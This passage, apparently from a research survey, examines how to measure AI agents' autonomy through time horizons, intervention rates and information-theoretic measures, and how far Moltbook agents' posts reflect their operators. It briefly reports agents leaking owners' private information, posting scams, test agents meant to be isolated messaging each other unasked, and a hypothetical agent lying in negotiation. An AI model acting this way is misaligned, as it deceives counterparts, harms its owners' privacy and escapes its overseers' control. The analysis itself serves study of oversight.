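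Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest version of this criticism. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's chart put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and a specialist who knows the system might be as much as ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is too big for that to explain, since projections for the newest models are 33 times the OpenAI figure. The projections are less certain than METR's measurements, but his main point seems sound. An operator who wants to know how long an agent can safely work alone should check records of similar work before turning to a benchmark.

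Total running time doesn't measure how long agents work unattended, because it depends as much on how many agents a person starts. The Russian news site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents at OpenAI went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. The higher figure is over 45 hours in every 24, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. More than two thirds of them had at least four running at the same time.

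### Counting the decisions that need a person

Another approach ignores time and counts decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a mandatory human-intervention rate for agents that do chemistry:

R = (mandatory human gates) / (consequential decisions).

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work can't continue until a person acts, such as when someone must check a laboratory protocol before the instruments run. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and limits a person sets at the start don't count as mandatory gates.

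Suppose the shop's agent makes five consequential decisions about the chairs. It picks an opening date, makes three counteroffers and accepts 18 March. If the manager has to sign off only the acceptance, the rate is 1/5, or 20%. If all five decisions need sign-off, the rate is 100%. If none do, it is zero, even if the manager reads every message and can stop the agent at any moment. The rate would also be zero for an experienced Claude Code user who has switched off approvals but interrupts 9% of turns, so it makes sense to report interruptions as well.

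One advantage of the rate is that a faster model doesn't change it, but it does depend on what counts as a decision. If the agent haggled through 15 more counteroffers before accepting, the rate would fall from 20% to 5%, although the manager would still control the only step that binds the shop. Li and colleagues count only consequential decisions, which helps only if people agree on which decisions are consequential. Weighting decisions by how hard they are to reverse would probably improve the measure.

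In a negotiation, an approval requirement on one side also delays the other. Suppose the factory lets its agent commit to dates without approval, so the rate at which it needs approval is zero. The agent still can't conclude a deal until the shop's manager signs.

### Two agents and no person

Now suppose that the conversation about the chairs happens in two versions, with nobody watching and neither side requiring approval. The factory's agent bargains hard in one version and accepts whatever date the shop's agent names in the other. In both versions, the intervention rate is zero, every action is approved automatically, and no user interrupts, so none of these three measures can distinguish them.

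Turn length depends on when the measurement ends. If it ends after each reply, both agents have turns of a few seconds, and the one that writes longer replies scores higher. If it continues until a person comes back, both agents' turns last the whole conversation, and the program's cap on turns may determine that length. By this second measure, the 35 conversations that fell into repetition in the experiment by Maiti and colleagues would look like long stretches of independent work.

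A time horizon wouldn't help much. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, according to METR, none of the tasks in its original paper involved other autonomous agents, and that METR expected cooperating or competing with them to make tasks harder. The horizon might help the factory judge whether its agent can work out the cost of overtime, but not whether the agent will hold to a date once the shop's agent pushes back, and the same model, with the same horizon, could be used in both versions.

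Claude's ten-point score is the only figure that might separate the two versions, and it might do so partly by accident. The other agent's messages usually appear where a human user's would, and Claude already tends to see human involvement where there is none. It could easily mistake the shop's agent for a person, and then score the compliant factory agent low for following instructions and the stubborn one higher. A rater that recognised both speakers as agents might score both versions as highly autonomous, since no person was directing either agent.

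## Can autonomy be calculated from behaviour?

Self-determination, the last of the four kinds of autonomy, is how far an agent's next state follows from its own past, regardless of whether a person steps in. In principle, anyone with enough transcripts of two agents talking could calculate it for each agent.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed two ways to do this. Let S be the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. The unconditioned measure is I(S′;S), the number of bits that the system's present state reveals about its next one. The conditioned measure is I(S′;S|E), the number of bits that S adds for someone who already knows E. (The original proposal conditions on the environment's history, but one step is enough to show how it works.)

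They recommend the conditioned measure when the system can't affect its environment, so that patterns from outside don't count towards the system's autonomy. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend the unconditioned measure, because conditioning would exclude patterns the system created.

In a dialogue, an observer has to know who is in control before choosing a measure. Suppose the shop uses the fixed concession rule, which offers 10, 13, 15, 17 and 18 March regardless of the replies, and the factory's agent always answers with the shop's last date plus one day. Each of the shop's offers identifies the next one, so if the four steps between offers are equally common in the data, the shop scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits on the unconditioned measure. The factory's agent also scores 2 bits, since its 11 March is always followed by its 14 March, even though it only copies the shop.

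Conditioning corrects the factory's score to 0, because the factory's reply can be predicted exactly from the shop's latest date and the factory's own past adds nothing. But the shop's score also falls to 0, because the shop's last offer can be inferred from the factory's last reply. To get the sensible answer, 2 bits for the shop and 0 for the factory, we would have to use a different measure for each. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that when system and environment influence each other, it remains ambiguous which caused the pattern.

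### The difference between the two measures

Information from two sources can be counted in either order, as long as the source counted second gets credit only for what it adds. This is the chain rule, and Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use it to split the predictability of the system's next state in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

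I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

The left sides are equal, so the right sides are too. Rearranging them gives

I(S′;S) − I(S′;S|E) = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S).

The last term, I(S′;E|S), is the flow of new information from the environment into the system. It is the one-step form of transfer entropy. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) calculates a version of transfer entropy for real text. When the flow is zero, the system is informationally closed, which loosely means that an observer can describe it without referring to its environment (*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, 2014).

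A clock in a sealed room is trivially closed, because nothing outside the room predicts the position of its hands, so both I(S′;E) and the flow are zero. A fisherman who has memorised the tide table is non-trivially closed. The tide predicts a lot about what he will do next but adds nothing to what his memory already predicts, so I(S′;E) is high while the flow is zero. The difference between the two autonomy measures is therefore large, which is why it measures non-trivial informational closure (NTIC).

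A system can have a high NTIC without modelling its environment, although researchers often interpret a high NTIC as a sign of such a model. In the chairs example, both speakers have an NTIC of 2 bits, but the shop's rule has no model of the factory. The shop's NTIC is high because the factory copies the shop.

### Four conversations, one bit at a time

Suppose two speakers, A and B, each say 0 or 1 at every step. They speak at the same moment, and each hears what the other said. The table shows A's scores over many such conversations and the flow of information in each direction.

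| What the speakers do | A's score, unconditioned | A's score, conditioned on B | Flow from A to B | Flow from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flips a fresh coin every time; B copies A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A picks a random bit and repeats it for ever; B copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B copy each other, from independent random starts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A says 0 if the last two bits matched and 1 if they differed; B flips coins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

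When A flips coins, it determines everything B says but has no autonomy on either measure, because its last flip doesn't predict its next one. Influence and self-determination can therefore come apart completely. (Influence is closer to what empowerment captures, a quantity that *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates for agents.)

When A repeats one bit, B matches it after the first step, and from then on B gets the same scores as A. The flow is zero in both directions, even though B only copies A. In a single transcript where both say 1 a thousand times, there is no uncertainty to measure, so every score is zero. The 1 bit in the table appears only because A picks 0 in half of the conversations and 1 in the other half.

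When the speakers copy each other, all of A's next bit seems to come from B, although B copied it from A one step earlier. Krakauer and colleagues separate the information flowing into a system into the part that could be predicted from the system's own earlier state and the part that is new. Here, the first part is 1 bit and the second is 0 bits, so an observer who looks back two steps instead of one would find no flow from B. The same could happen with agents that quote each other, because a phrase that the factory seems to have introduced may have come from the shop originally.

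The last conversation works like the two coins and the bell, and its NTIC is 0 − 1 = −1. Krakauer and colleagues expect NTIC to be high when a system and its environment combine in complex ways like this. That seems to be a slip, because they also say that in this case the conditioned measure exceeds the unconditioned one, which makes NTIC negative.

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) splits the information more finely. Some is unique to the system, some is shared (available from either source) and some is synergistic (available only from both together). The unconditioned measure is unique plus shared information, the conditioned measure is unique plus synergistic, and NTIC is shared minus synergistic. Ingel and colleagues suggest that unique information alone may be the best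 measure of autonomy.

Measuring only agent A's unique information would avoid having to decide whether synergy counts, but it doesn't help when A repeats one bit and agent B copies it. The bit is then entirely shared, so A's unique information is zero and A still isn't credited with having chosen it. Researchers also haven't agreed on a formula for separating unique, shared and synergistic information.

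### Flipping a bit

By changing what each agent says, an experimenter can find out which one controls the dialogue, even when an observer can't tell. Suppose A is repeating 1 and B is copying it. If we change A's bit to 0, A keeps saying 0 and B follows one step later. If we change B's bit instead, B says 0 once and then returns to 1. Together, these results show that A is the source.

Now suppose that A and B copy each other and both happen to start with 1. The transcript is again an endless run of 1s. But if we change A's bit to 0, the 0 passes to B, then back to A, and keeps moving between them. Flipping a bit therefore distinguishes two conversations that have identical transcripts.

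Bertschinger and colleagues turn this idea into a causal measure for cases where the interaction structure is known. The experimenter sets the system's state at random, which breaks its connection with the environment, and then calculates how much information that state carries about the next one. When A repeats and B copies, A scores 1 bit and B scores 0. In the chairs example, the shop's rule scores 2 bits and the factory's agent scores 0, as they should. In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), Aguilera and Di Paolo likewise argue that correlations can't separate a system's contributions from its environment's, and that perturbing the system is better.

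It doesn't settle who controls the conversation in which A combines the two bits. Flipping either agent's bit changes what A says next, but flipping both changes nothing. As with the bell, we would need a convention to divide the credit. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases nobody can attribute the cause to the system or the environment alone. Real agreements have some of this structure. For example, if the chairs deal closes only when both agents name the same date, neither agent can close it alone.

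### Predicting numbers

If the messages are numbers, such as dates or prices, regression offers a simpler method. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, defines G-autonomy as the extent to which a variable's own past helps predict its future, beyond what the past of its environment predicts. In its usual form, this compares the errors of two regressions:

G = ln(V₁ / V₂),

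where V₁ is the variance of the errors when only the environment's past is used, and V₂ is the variance when the system's own past is added. Suppose that predicting the shop's next date from the factory's earlier offers leaves an error variance of 8, and that adding the shop's own earlier offers reduces it to 2. The ratio is 4 and G is about 1.39. For normally distributed variables, half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio equals the conditioned measure, which here is 1 bit.

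Seth tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy. The measure needs far less data than estimating the probability of every combination of states, but like the conditioned measure, it would give a score of zero to a shop whose partner copies it. With ordinary linear regression, it would also give A a score of 0 in the combined-bit conversation, where the conditioned measure gives 1, because neither bit has a linear relationship with the result.

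### Agents simple enough to know completely

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on agents whose workings were fully known. Each agent was a network of at most 12 on-off units, which served as sensors, hidden units or motors. Simulated evolution changed the units' connections and logic, favouring agents that followed a path to a goal.

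Symbols along the path marked left and right turns. In the easy task, each symbol always meant the same thing. In two harder tasks, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent benefited from working them out and remembering them. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each task and analysed the 97 resulting agents that completed every path, 50 from the easy task and 47 from the harder ones.

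| Measure | What it calculates | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-motor information | How much the sensors reveal about the next movement | Behaviour, since agents that behave identically must score identically |
| Conditioned autonomy | What the agent's own state adds to its last four sensor readings | The task, at about 0 bits for the easy one and 1 bit for the harder ones |
| Unconditioned autonomy | How much the agent's state reveals about its next state | The task, with the highest scores in agents whose hidden units formed loops |
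| Causal version of conditioned autonomy | The same as conditioned autonomy, but with the units set to every possible state | The task and the internal structure |
| Integrated information | How far the parts constrain one another as a single whole | Mostly internal structure, and always zero without loops between hidden units |
| Hidden units' causal share | How much of a movement's direct cause lies in the hidden units | Differences between individual agents, even on the same task |

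The conditioned measure barely varied among agents that did the same task, although their networks were very different. Its causal version varied a lot. The causal share of the hidden units didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy, so an agent could rank high on that share and low on another measure.

Albantakis concludes that how a system works matters for its autonomy, and that two systems that behave identically can differ greatly in autonomy. This is more persuasive about what a system is than about who steers a dialogue. If two agents would give the same reply to every possible message, a factory negotiating with one of them has no reason to care which one it is. But a transcript covers only a few possible messages, so an experimenter would still need to try unusual ones.

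The single bit in the harder tasks was probably the meaning of the symbols, which the agent had learned from its environment earlier in the trial. Albantakis expects that conditioning on more of the past might reduce it to zero, and that with a long enough history the measure may detect only random noise in the system. She argues that memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted entirely. Bertschinger (2009) similarly found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in a later research report, also called *Autonomy*.

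Suppose the factory's agent mentions an overtime charge in its first message, and the shop's agent raises its offer because of it six messages later. A calculation that includes only the last few messages attributes the raise to the shop's agent acting on its own memory, while one that goes back to the first message attributes it to the factory's agent. Neither seems wrong, so anyone publishing a score should state how much of the history it covers.

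Ingel and colleagues showed that the measures can also track the use of memory in a trained neural network. Their agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of symbols that was sometimes hidden. When they hid the pattern more often, a larger share of the predictable information came from the conditioned measure, even where the number of bits fell. We would expect this if the agent relied more on its memory when it could see less.

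### Where does a language model end?

To apply any of these measures to a language model, we first have to decide what belongs to the system. The obvious candidate is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that shape every reply. They contribute no bits, because they stay the same throughout a conversation and a constant has no entropy. The system prompt contributes none for the same reason. If the shop's prompt makes its agent answer "10 March" every time, the agent scores zero on every observational measure, even though nothing the factory writes can change its answer. We could detect these influences only by comparing conversations with different prompts or models.

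*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) defines a model's state as its activations after it has read the tokens so far. This is a reasonable description of the computation, but the activations also carry information about everything the other agent has said. If all the activations count as the agent's state, an agent that only reacts to its partner may look self-determined, because its partner's messages are part of that state. If only the agent's last message counts as its state, the measure leaves out its earlier messages and any notes it keeps between conversations.

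Krakauer and colleagues propose finding the boundary by experiment, enlarging the system one variable at a time and keeping each addition that raises autonomy and reduces the inflow from outside. This works well for two speakers who copy each other. Speaker A alone has an unconditioned autonomy of 0 bits and an inflow of 1 bit, while the pair has an autonomy of 2 bits and no inflow, so the procedure treats the pair as the individual.

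This way of choosing the system's boundary works less well when A flips coins and B copies the results. If we start with B, adding A raises the score from 0 to 1 and removes the inflow, so A belongs to the system. If we start with A, there is no inflow to remove, so there is less reason to add B. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither autonomy measure can fall when the system grows, so the scores can't show that we have included too much. Albantakis adds that measures of informational closure may not distinguish one unified system from several independent ones.

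### Too many messages and too little data

The agents in Albantakis's study had at most 2¹², or 4,096, possible states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10²⁵⁰ different messages of 50 tokens, far too many for anyone to list the transitions between them. Aguilera and Di Paolo point out that measures of integrated information become impractical for much smaller systems.

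The usual solution is to group states. Ingel and colleagues sorted the values of a 32-unit memory into 15 bins. For the chairs, we could reduce each message to the date it proposes, but this would discard threats, reasons and conditions. Another way of grouping the messages could also give a different score. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish the variables that a system's own dynamics generate from those an observer uses to describe it. A date we extract from a message is a variable of the second kind, and the model may be responding to something else.

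Even dates require a lot of data. Suppose both agents pick dates at random from 11 possibilities, so that every true score is zero, and we record 600 steps, the number Ingel and colleagues collected each time they measured their agent. If we count how often each combination occurs, the unconditioned measure will average around 0.1 bits. The conditioned measure will average about 1.3 bits, because it spreads the same data over 1,331 combinations. Without a correction for this bias, two agents choosing at random would appear to have quite a lot of self-determination.

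A further problem is that the score depends on random sampling. At a temperature of zero, an agent's instructions and its partner's messages fully determine the agent's earlier messages. Once we condition on all of the partner's messages, the agent's own past adds no information, so its score is zero. At higher temperatures, the agent can score above zero only if earlier random choices have lasting effects. For example, if the shop's agent happens to open with 12 March and then sticks to it, its score rises, much as A's does when A repeats a random bit.

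Whether this counts as autonomy depends partly on how autonomy is defined. It seems better to treat sampling as a source of variation that makes some dependencies visible than as a requirement for agency. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) treats sampling at temperatures above zero as the choice that agency requires. On that view, an operator could remove an agent's agency by setting the temperature to zero, even if the agent went on to negotiate in almost the same way.

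Language models have a big advantage over animals and cells because an experimenter can restart them from exactly the same point. Each agent also has its own record of the conversation, so we could change the shop agent's record of its own messages without changing the factory agent's copy. If the shop agent's next offer changes, its behaviour depends on its own past. We could then restore that record and change only the factory agent's copy. This wouldn't give a complete measure of autonomy, but it would apply the logic of the flipped bit to real messages without requiring a list of every possible state.

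### Measurements inside language-model systems

Researchers have started to apply related measures to language models, but not mainly to determine which of two agents is autonomous. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) looks inside single models, treating attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) or groups of specialised units called experts as the parts of the system, and each generated token as a time step. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) also covers systems of several agents and reports the unconditioned measure for groups of three, but a score for a whole group can't show which member is steering it.

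The closest application to dialogue involves Alter3, a humanoid robot. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida et al., 2025) describes how the robot runs more than 20 modules at the same time, many of which call language models. Three modules talk to one another so that the robot doesn't only react to what it sees. Others summarise or delete memories in a shared database, and one rewrites the system prompts of key modules. The robot ran for about 14 hours at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, where visitors could talk to it. Some modules switched themselves on and off according to the memories and reports of the system's state.

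Alter3 illustrates the boundary problem. Its prompts change as it runs, so they can count as part of its state, unlike the fixed prompt of the shop's agent. Its memories include what visitors have said. Its modules call external language models over the internet. If one module is the system, the other modules are part of its environment. If the whole robot is the system, the conversations between modules are internal, and the visitor is the environment.

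In *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, Ikegami applies NTIC to these modules. When a person is present, the modules reorganise and NTIC moves towards zero. He interprets this as the emergence of collective agency, in which the ability to predict what happens next no longer lies in one module but is spread across the system and its human partner. He sees the same pattern in the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*.

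This interpretation is possible, but a value near zero is weak evidence for it. NTIC is shared minus synergistic information, so it is zero when both are absent and also when both are large and equal. In the one-bit conversations, A has an NTIC of zero when it flips coins and ignores B, which is not collective agency. A visitor who only made the modules less predictable could have the same effect. Reporting shared and synergistic information separately would rule out some of these explanations. To find out how much the result depends on the visitor, researchers could restart the modules from the same memories and change only the visitor's words.

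## Are an agent's messages its own or its operator's?

An experimenter who can restart an agent and change one input can find out what its next message depends on, but outsiders usually see only the messages and their timestamps. This became a practical problem in January 2026 with the opening of Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this as a sign of what AI agents do when left alone, which would be a mistake if operators had told the agents to do it.

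### How a Moltbook agent works

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines. The operator describes the agent in text files, which OpenClaw loads into the model's prompt. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md contains its operating rules, and HEARTBEAT.md covers what to do each time it wakes up. MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, which covers how often to visit the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent has helped its human with.

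A timer starts the agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. The agent then browses the forum, decides whether to post, comment or vote, and goes dormant. It can post at 2 a.m., 6 a.m. and 10 a.m. while its operator is asleep. The timer started each of these sessions, and a person may have written the agent's instructions for them, even though the posts look spontaneous.

People can also intervene directly. According to documentation cited by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, humans cannot write posts on Moltbook themselves. But the news site 404 Media found that an unprotected database let anyone post as any agent, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*. The security company Wiz found from the same data that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents.

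### Timing as a sign of human prompting

Li tries to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should do so at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and took every account with at least five. The next step was to list the intervals between each account's posts, drop any under one second as duplicates, and calculate the coefficient of variation:

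CoV = s / m,

where s is the standard deviation of the intervals and m is their mean. An agent with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a CoV of about 1.3. Li left comments out, because an agent can answer a mention immediately without waiting for its timer.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classed accounts |
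|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify. So the 54.8% of frequent posters make up under a tenth of all accounts.

The cut-offs can also misclassify autonomous agents that don't post every time they wake. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, with no person involved. Its CoV will be about 0.7, which counts as mixed. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups.

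Li compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human influence. One was the content of posts, such as advertising, reports of a completed task or a forced display of being an AI. The other was the owner's Twitter account, since an account with no followers may exist only to register agents. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Both associations were 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li concludes that timing and the other signs capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but we would see the same result if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

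Timing between accounts gave a clearer result. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together 877 times, so somebody was probably coordinating the accounts. Their comments were varied enough that Li leaves open whether they had one operator or several.

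### The shutdown

Li has no list of posts known to be human or autonomous, so relies mainly on a natural experiment. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When it returned on 3 February, a person had to set up new login credentials for every agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that the human-operated accounts came back first, and therefore that the timing classes do distinguish human-operated accounts from autonomous ones.

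It isn't clear that human-prompted agents returned first after the restart. Li says elsewhere that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators did, to explain why the share of accounts posting at regular intervals rose to 47.9% in the following days. Every agent also needed a person to log it in again, so an early return mostly shows that the operator was paying attention.

The shutdown may even have created the irregular timing. Li describes removing intervals of under a second but not the long gap that the shutdown left. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before the breach and seven days after the restart would have 60 intervals of four hours and one of about 68. Its CoV would be 1.6, so it would count as human-influenced. Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the stated times are 68 hours apart, but even a 44-hour gap would give a CoV of 1.1. Any account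 that posted before the breach and resumed soon after the restart would have this gap, which could explain much of the 87.7%. Li finished the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Where the famous posts came from

For each of six much-discussed themes, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, looked up its author's timing class, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

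| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
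| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, partly because none of them began with a clearly regular account. But the timing class is known for only four of the first authors in the table, and only 15.3% of accounts with a timing class were regular. Four such accounts drawn at random would include no regular one about half the time.

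The falls in popularity are also weak evidence of human prompting. Talk of "my human" fell more than most themes, but Li attributes that talk to the suggestions in SKILL.md rather than to human prompting, so a large fall can have other causes. We also can't infer much about the other posts on a theme from the first one. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and agents could have written most of them after reading one another's posts, whoever wrote the first.

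Part of the conclusion has better evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site. People were probably behind some of the famous posts, but we can't tell from the timing data how many.

### A regular schedule with a human purpose

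Regular posting suggests that nobody prompted the agent at that moment, but even a perfect measure of timing would not show whether the operator had decided in advance what it would write about.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 people who run Moltbook agents. One had set up his agent to discuss whether people could afford food. When its replies became repetitive, he broadened its scope to finance. A change like this can affect every later post without altering the agent's timer. Such changes seem to be common. In a survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. These owners chose to reply and had unusually distinctive agents, so others may interfere less.

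In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) uses the term "delegated agency" for this arrangement, in which an automated system carries out instructions that a person wrote earlier. The company used a language model to classify 228,684 Moltbook posts, and the model flagged 18.3% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of the flagged posts were labelled manipulative, the category where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Only 1.5% of all posts were labelled malicious, a category that includes scams and attempts to steal login keys.

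10a Labs points out that a harmful post needn't reflect any intent of the agent's own, because an operator can put instructions for manipulation or spam in the configuration, which the agent then carries out at each wake-up. This is an accurate description of how the system works, but we don't know how many of the flagged posts came about that way, because the operators' files are private.

The company also found two accounts, probably under one operator, that posted the slogan "Karma for Karma" and similar text 5,295 times, including 4,999 times in a single minute. Li found posts with the same slogan and classed their timing as very irregular. Irregular timing does point to a human in this case, but nobody was prompting an agent 4,999 times a minute. A person had evidently written a script, so irregular timing doesn't show that someone prompted each post, and a person may still have planned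 posts that appear at regular intervals.

### Personality, model and operating rules

Researchers who control an agent's configuration files can test how much those files matter. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. One had OpenClaw's default files and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four differed from it in SOUL.md, four in the underlying model and four in AGENTS.md. All 13 had the same HEARTBEAT.md, with instructions to check notifications, comment on posts, upvote what they liked and write a post if they had something to say.

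The personalities were Oracle, which was meant to speak rarely but with certainty, and the talkative Explainer, argumentative Contrarian and agreeable Mirror. The model group used two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. For the operating rules, Wilson and colleagues combined two settings: whether an agent acted on its own judgement or first checked each action for accuracy and safety, and whether it kept its memory between sessions or started afresh.

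| What varied | Words per message | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Personality had the largest effect on length and style, partly because Wilson and colleagues picked extreme personalities and, in Oracle's case, more or less specified the length. A narrower range of personalities would have shown a smaller effect, as would a narrower range of patience numbers in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Still, a few paragraphs from an operator changed message length far more than switching to another company's model did.

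The choice of model probably mattered more than Wilson and colleagues suggest. They report that it had surprisingly little effect on how many communities an agent was active in, but the default agent was active in eight, while Sonnet and GPT-5.4, with the same files, were active in only one. The comparison is slightly confounded because the default agent was told to engage according to its personality file, while the model group was told simply to engage with the platform.

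The effect of the safety checks depended on memory. Among agents that checked each action, the one with memory was active in four communities and the one without in 11. Among agents that used their own judgement, the one with memory was active in eight and the one without in five. If this pattern is real, the effect comes from the combination of checks and memory and can't be attributed to either alone. It may not be real, because there was only one agent per condition and Wilson and colleagues report no significance tests. A second agent with identical files might have been active in a quite different number of communities.

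The experiment also shows that regular timing can hide an operator's instructions. The agents woke every 20 minutes, and each time the prompt told them to engage with Moltbook. If Contrarian had posted at nearly every wake-up, Li's method would have classified it as autonomous, although its operators had asked for both the posting and the arguing. SOUL.md works here much like a role that researchers assign in a two-agent experiment.

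### Influence without instructions

An operator can also shape an agent's messages without meaning to. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 Moltbook agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and compared the two on 43 features, such as topics, moral vocabulary, mood and punctuation. Agents resembled their owners more than chance would predict on 37 of the features. The resemblance was weak, with a median correlation of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, for the use of capital letters. But each owner's profile came from at most ten tweets, which would make any real resemblance look weaker.

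The correlations between agents and their owners don't seem to come mainly from people posting as their agents. When Luo and colleagues removed every agent with a CoV above 1.0, 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant. They suspect that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, since the same OpenClaw agent may also draft its owner's emails and read the owner's files. As evidence, they report that 33 of the correlations held among agents with no public profile text. But an agent with an empty profile can still have a long and detailed SOUL.md, so the correlations could still come from what is written there.

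Asking an agent doesn't settle whether its messages are its own or its operator's. Lai and colleagues had some owners question their agents and return the answers unedited. One agent, which promoted its owner's business platform, replied, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." This may be accurate, but the answer comes from the same model and instructions as the posts, so it isn't independent evidence about either.

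### Assigning a message to its source

Agents can also send messages that no operator wanted. In August 2026, METR reported that test agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages nobody had asked them to send. To distinguish such a case from delegated agency, an investigator needs logs that record what started the session, what the model had read by then, and whether the model generated the text or a person typed it. Moltbook's public record lacks this information, and Lai and colleagues note that the site doesn't store whether people drafted or edited their agents' posts. The logs should also cover changes to the configuration files, because OpenClaw can let an agent edit its own SOUL.md, so the model may have written part of the instructions attributed to the operator.

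If the model did generate the message, the investigator can rerun the model. Suppose the factory's agent tells the shop that it can't deliver the chairs before 30 March, when it could deliver on the 14th. Its system prompt says to "give nothing away". The investigator restarts the agent from the same point 20 times and gets the false claim 18 times, so it wasn't a fluke of sampling. The investigator then repeats the test without that line in the prompt, and again with the line restored but a different model.

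| | The claim disappears with another model | The claim survives with another model |
|---|---|---|
| **It disappears without the instruction** | It needs both the operator's text and the model | It comes from the operator's text |
| **It survives without the instruction** | It comes from the model | It comes from something else, such as the shop's messages or a habit that both models share |

Real results will be less clear-cut. If removing the line cuts the false claims from 18 to 10, the instruction made them more likely but doesn't fully explain them. Testing one replacement model isn't enough, because it might happen to make the same false claims. The agent's memories need to be tested in the same way as its instructions, since they may contain the owner's words or another agent's. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 34 of 50 owners said that other agents' reactions had influenced their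 agent quite a bit or a great deal.

A message can also come from the operator's text without being what the operator wanted. An agent told to "give nothing away" might lie, even though the operator didn't ask it to. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied had revealed personal information about their owners, such as health or financial details, that wasn't in the agent's public profile. The information came from the owners, but few of them would have approved its publication. Reruns can trace what produced a message like this, but deciding whether the operator authorised it requires reading the operator's instructions.

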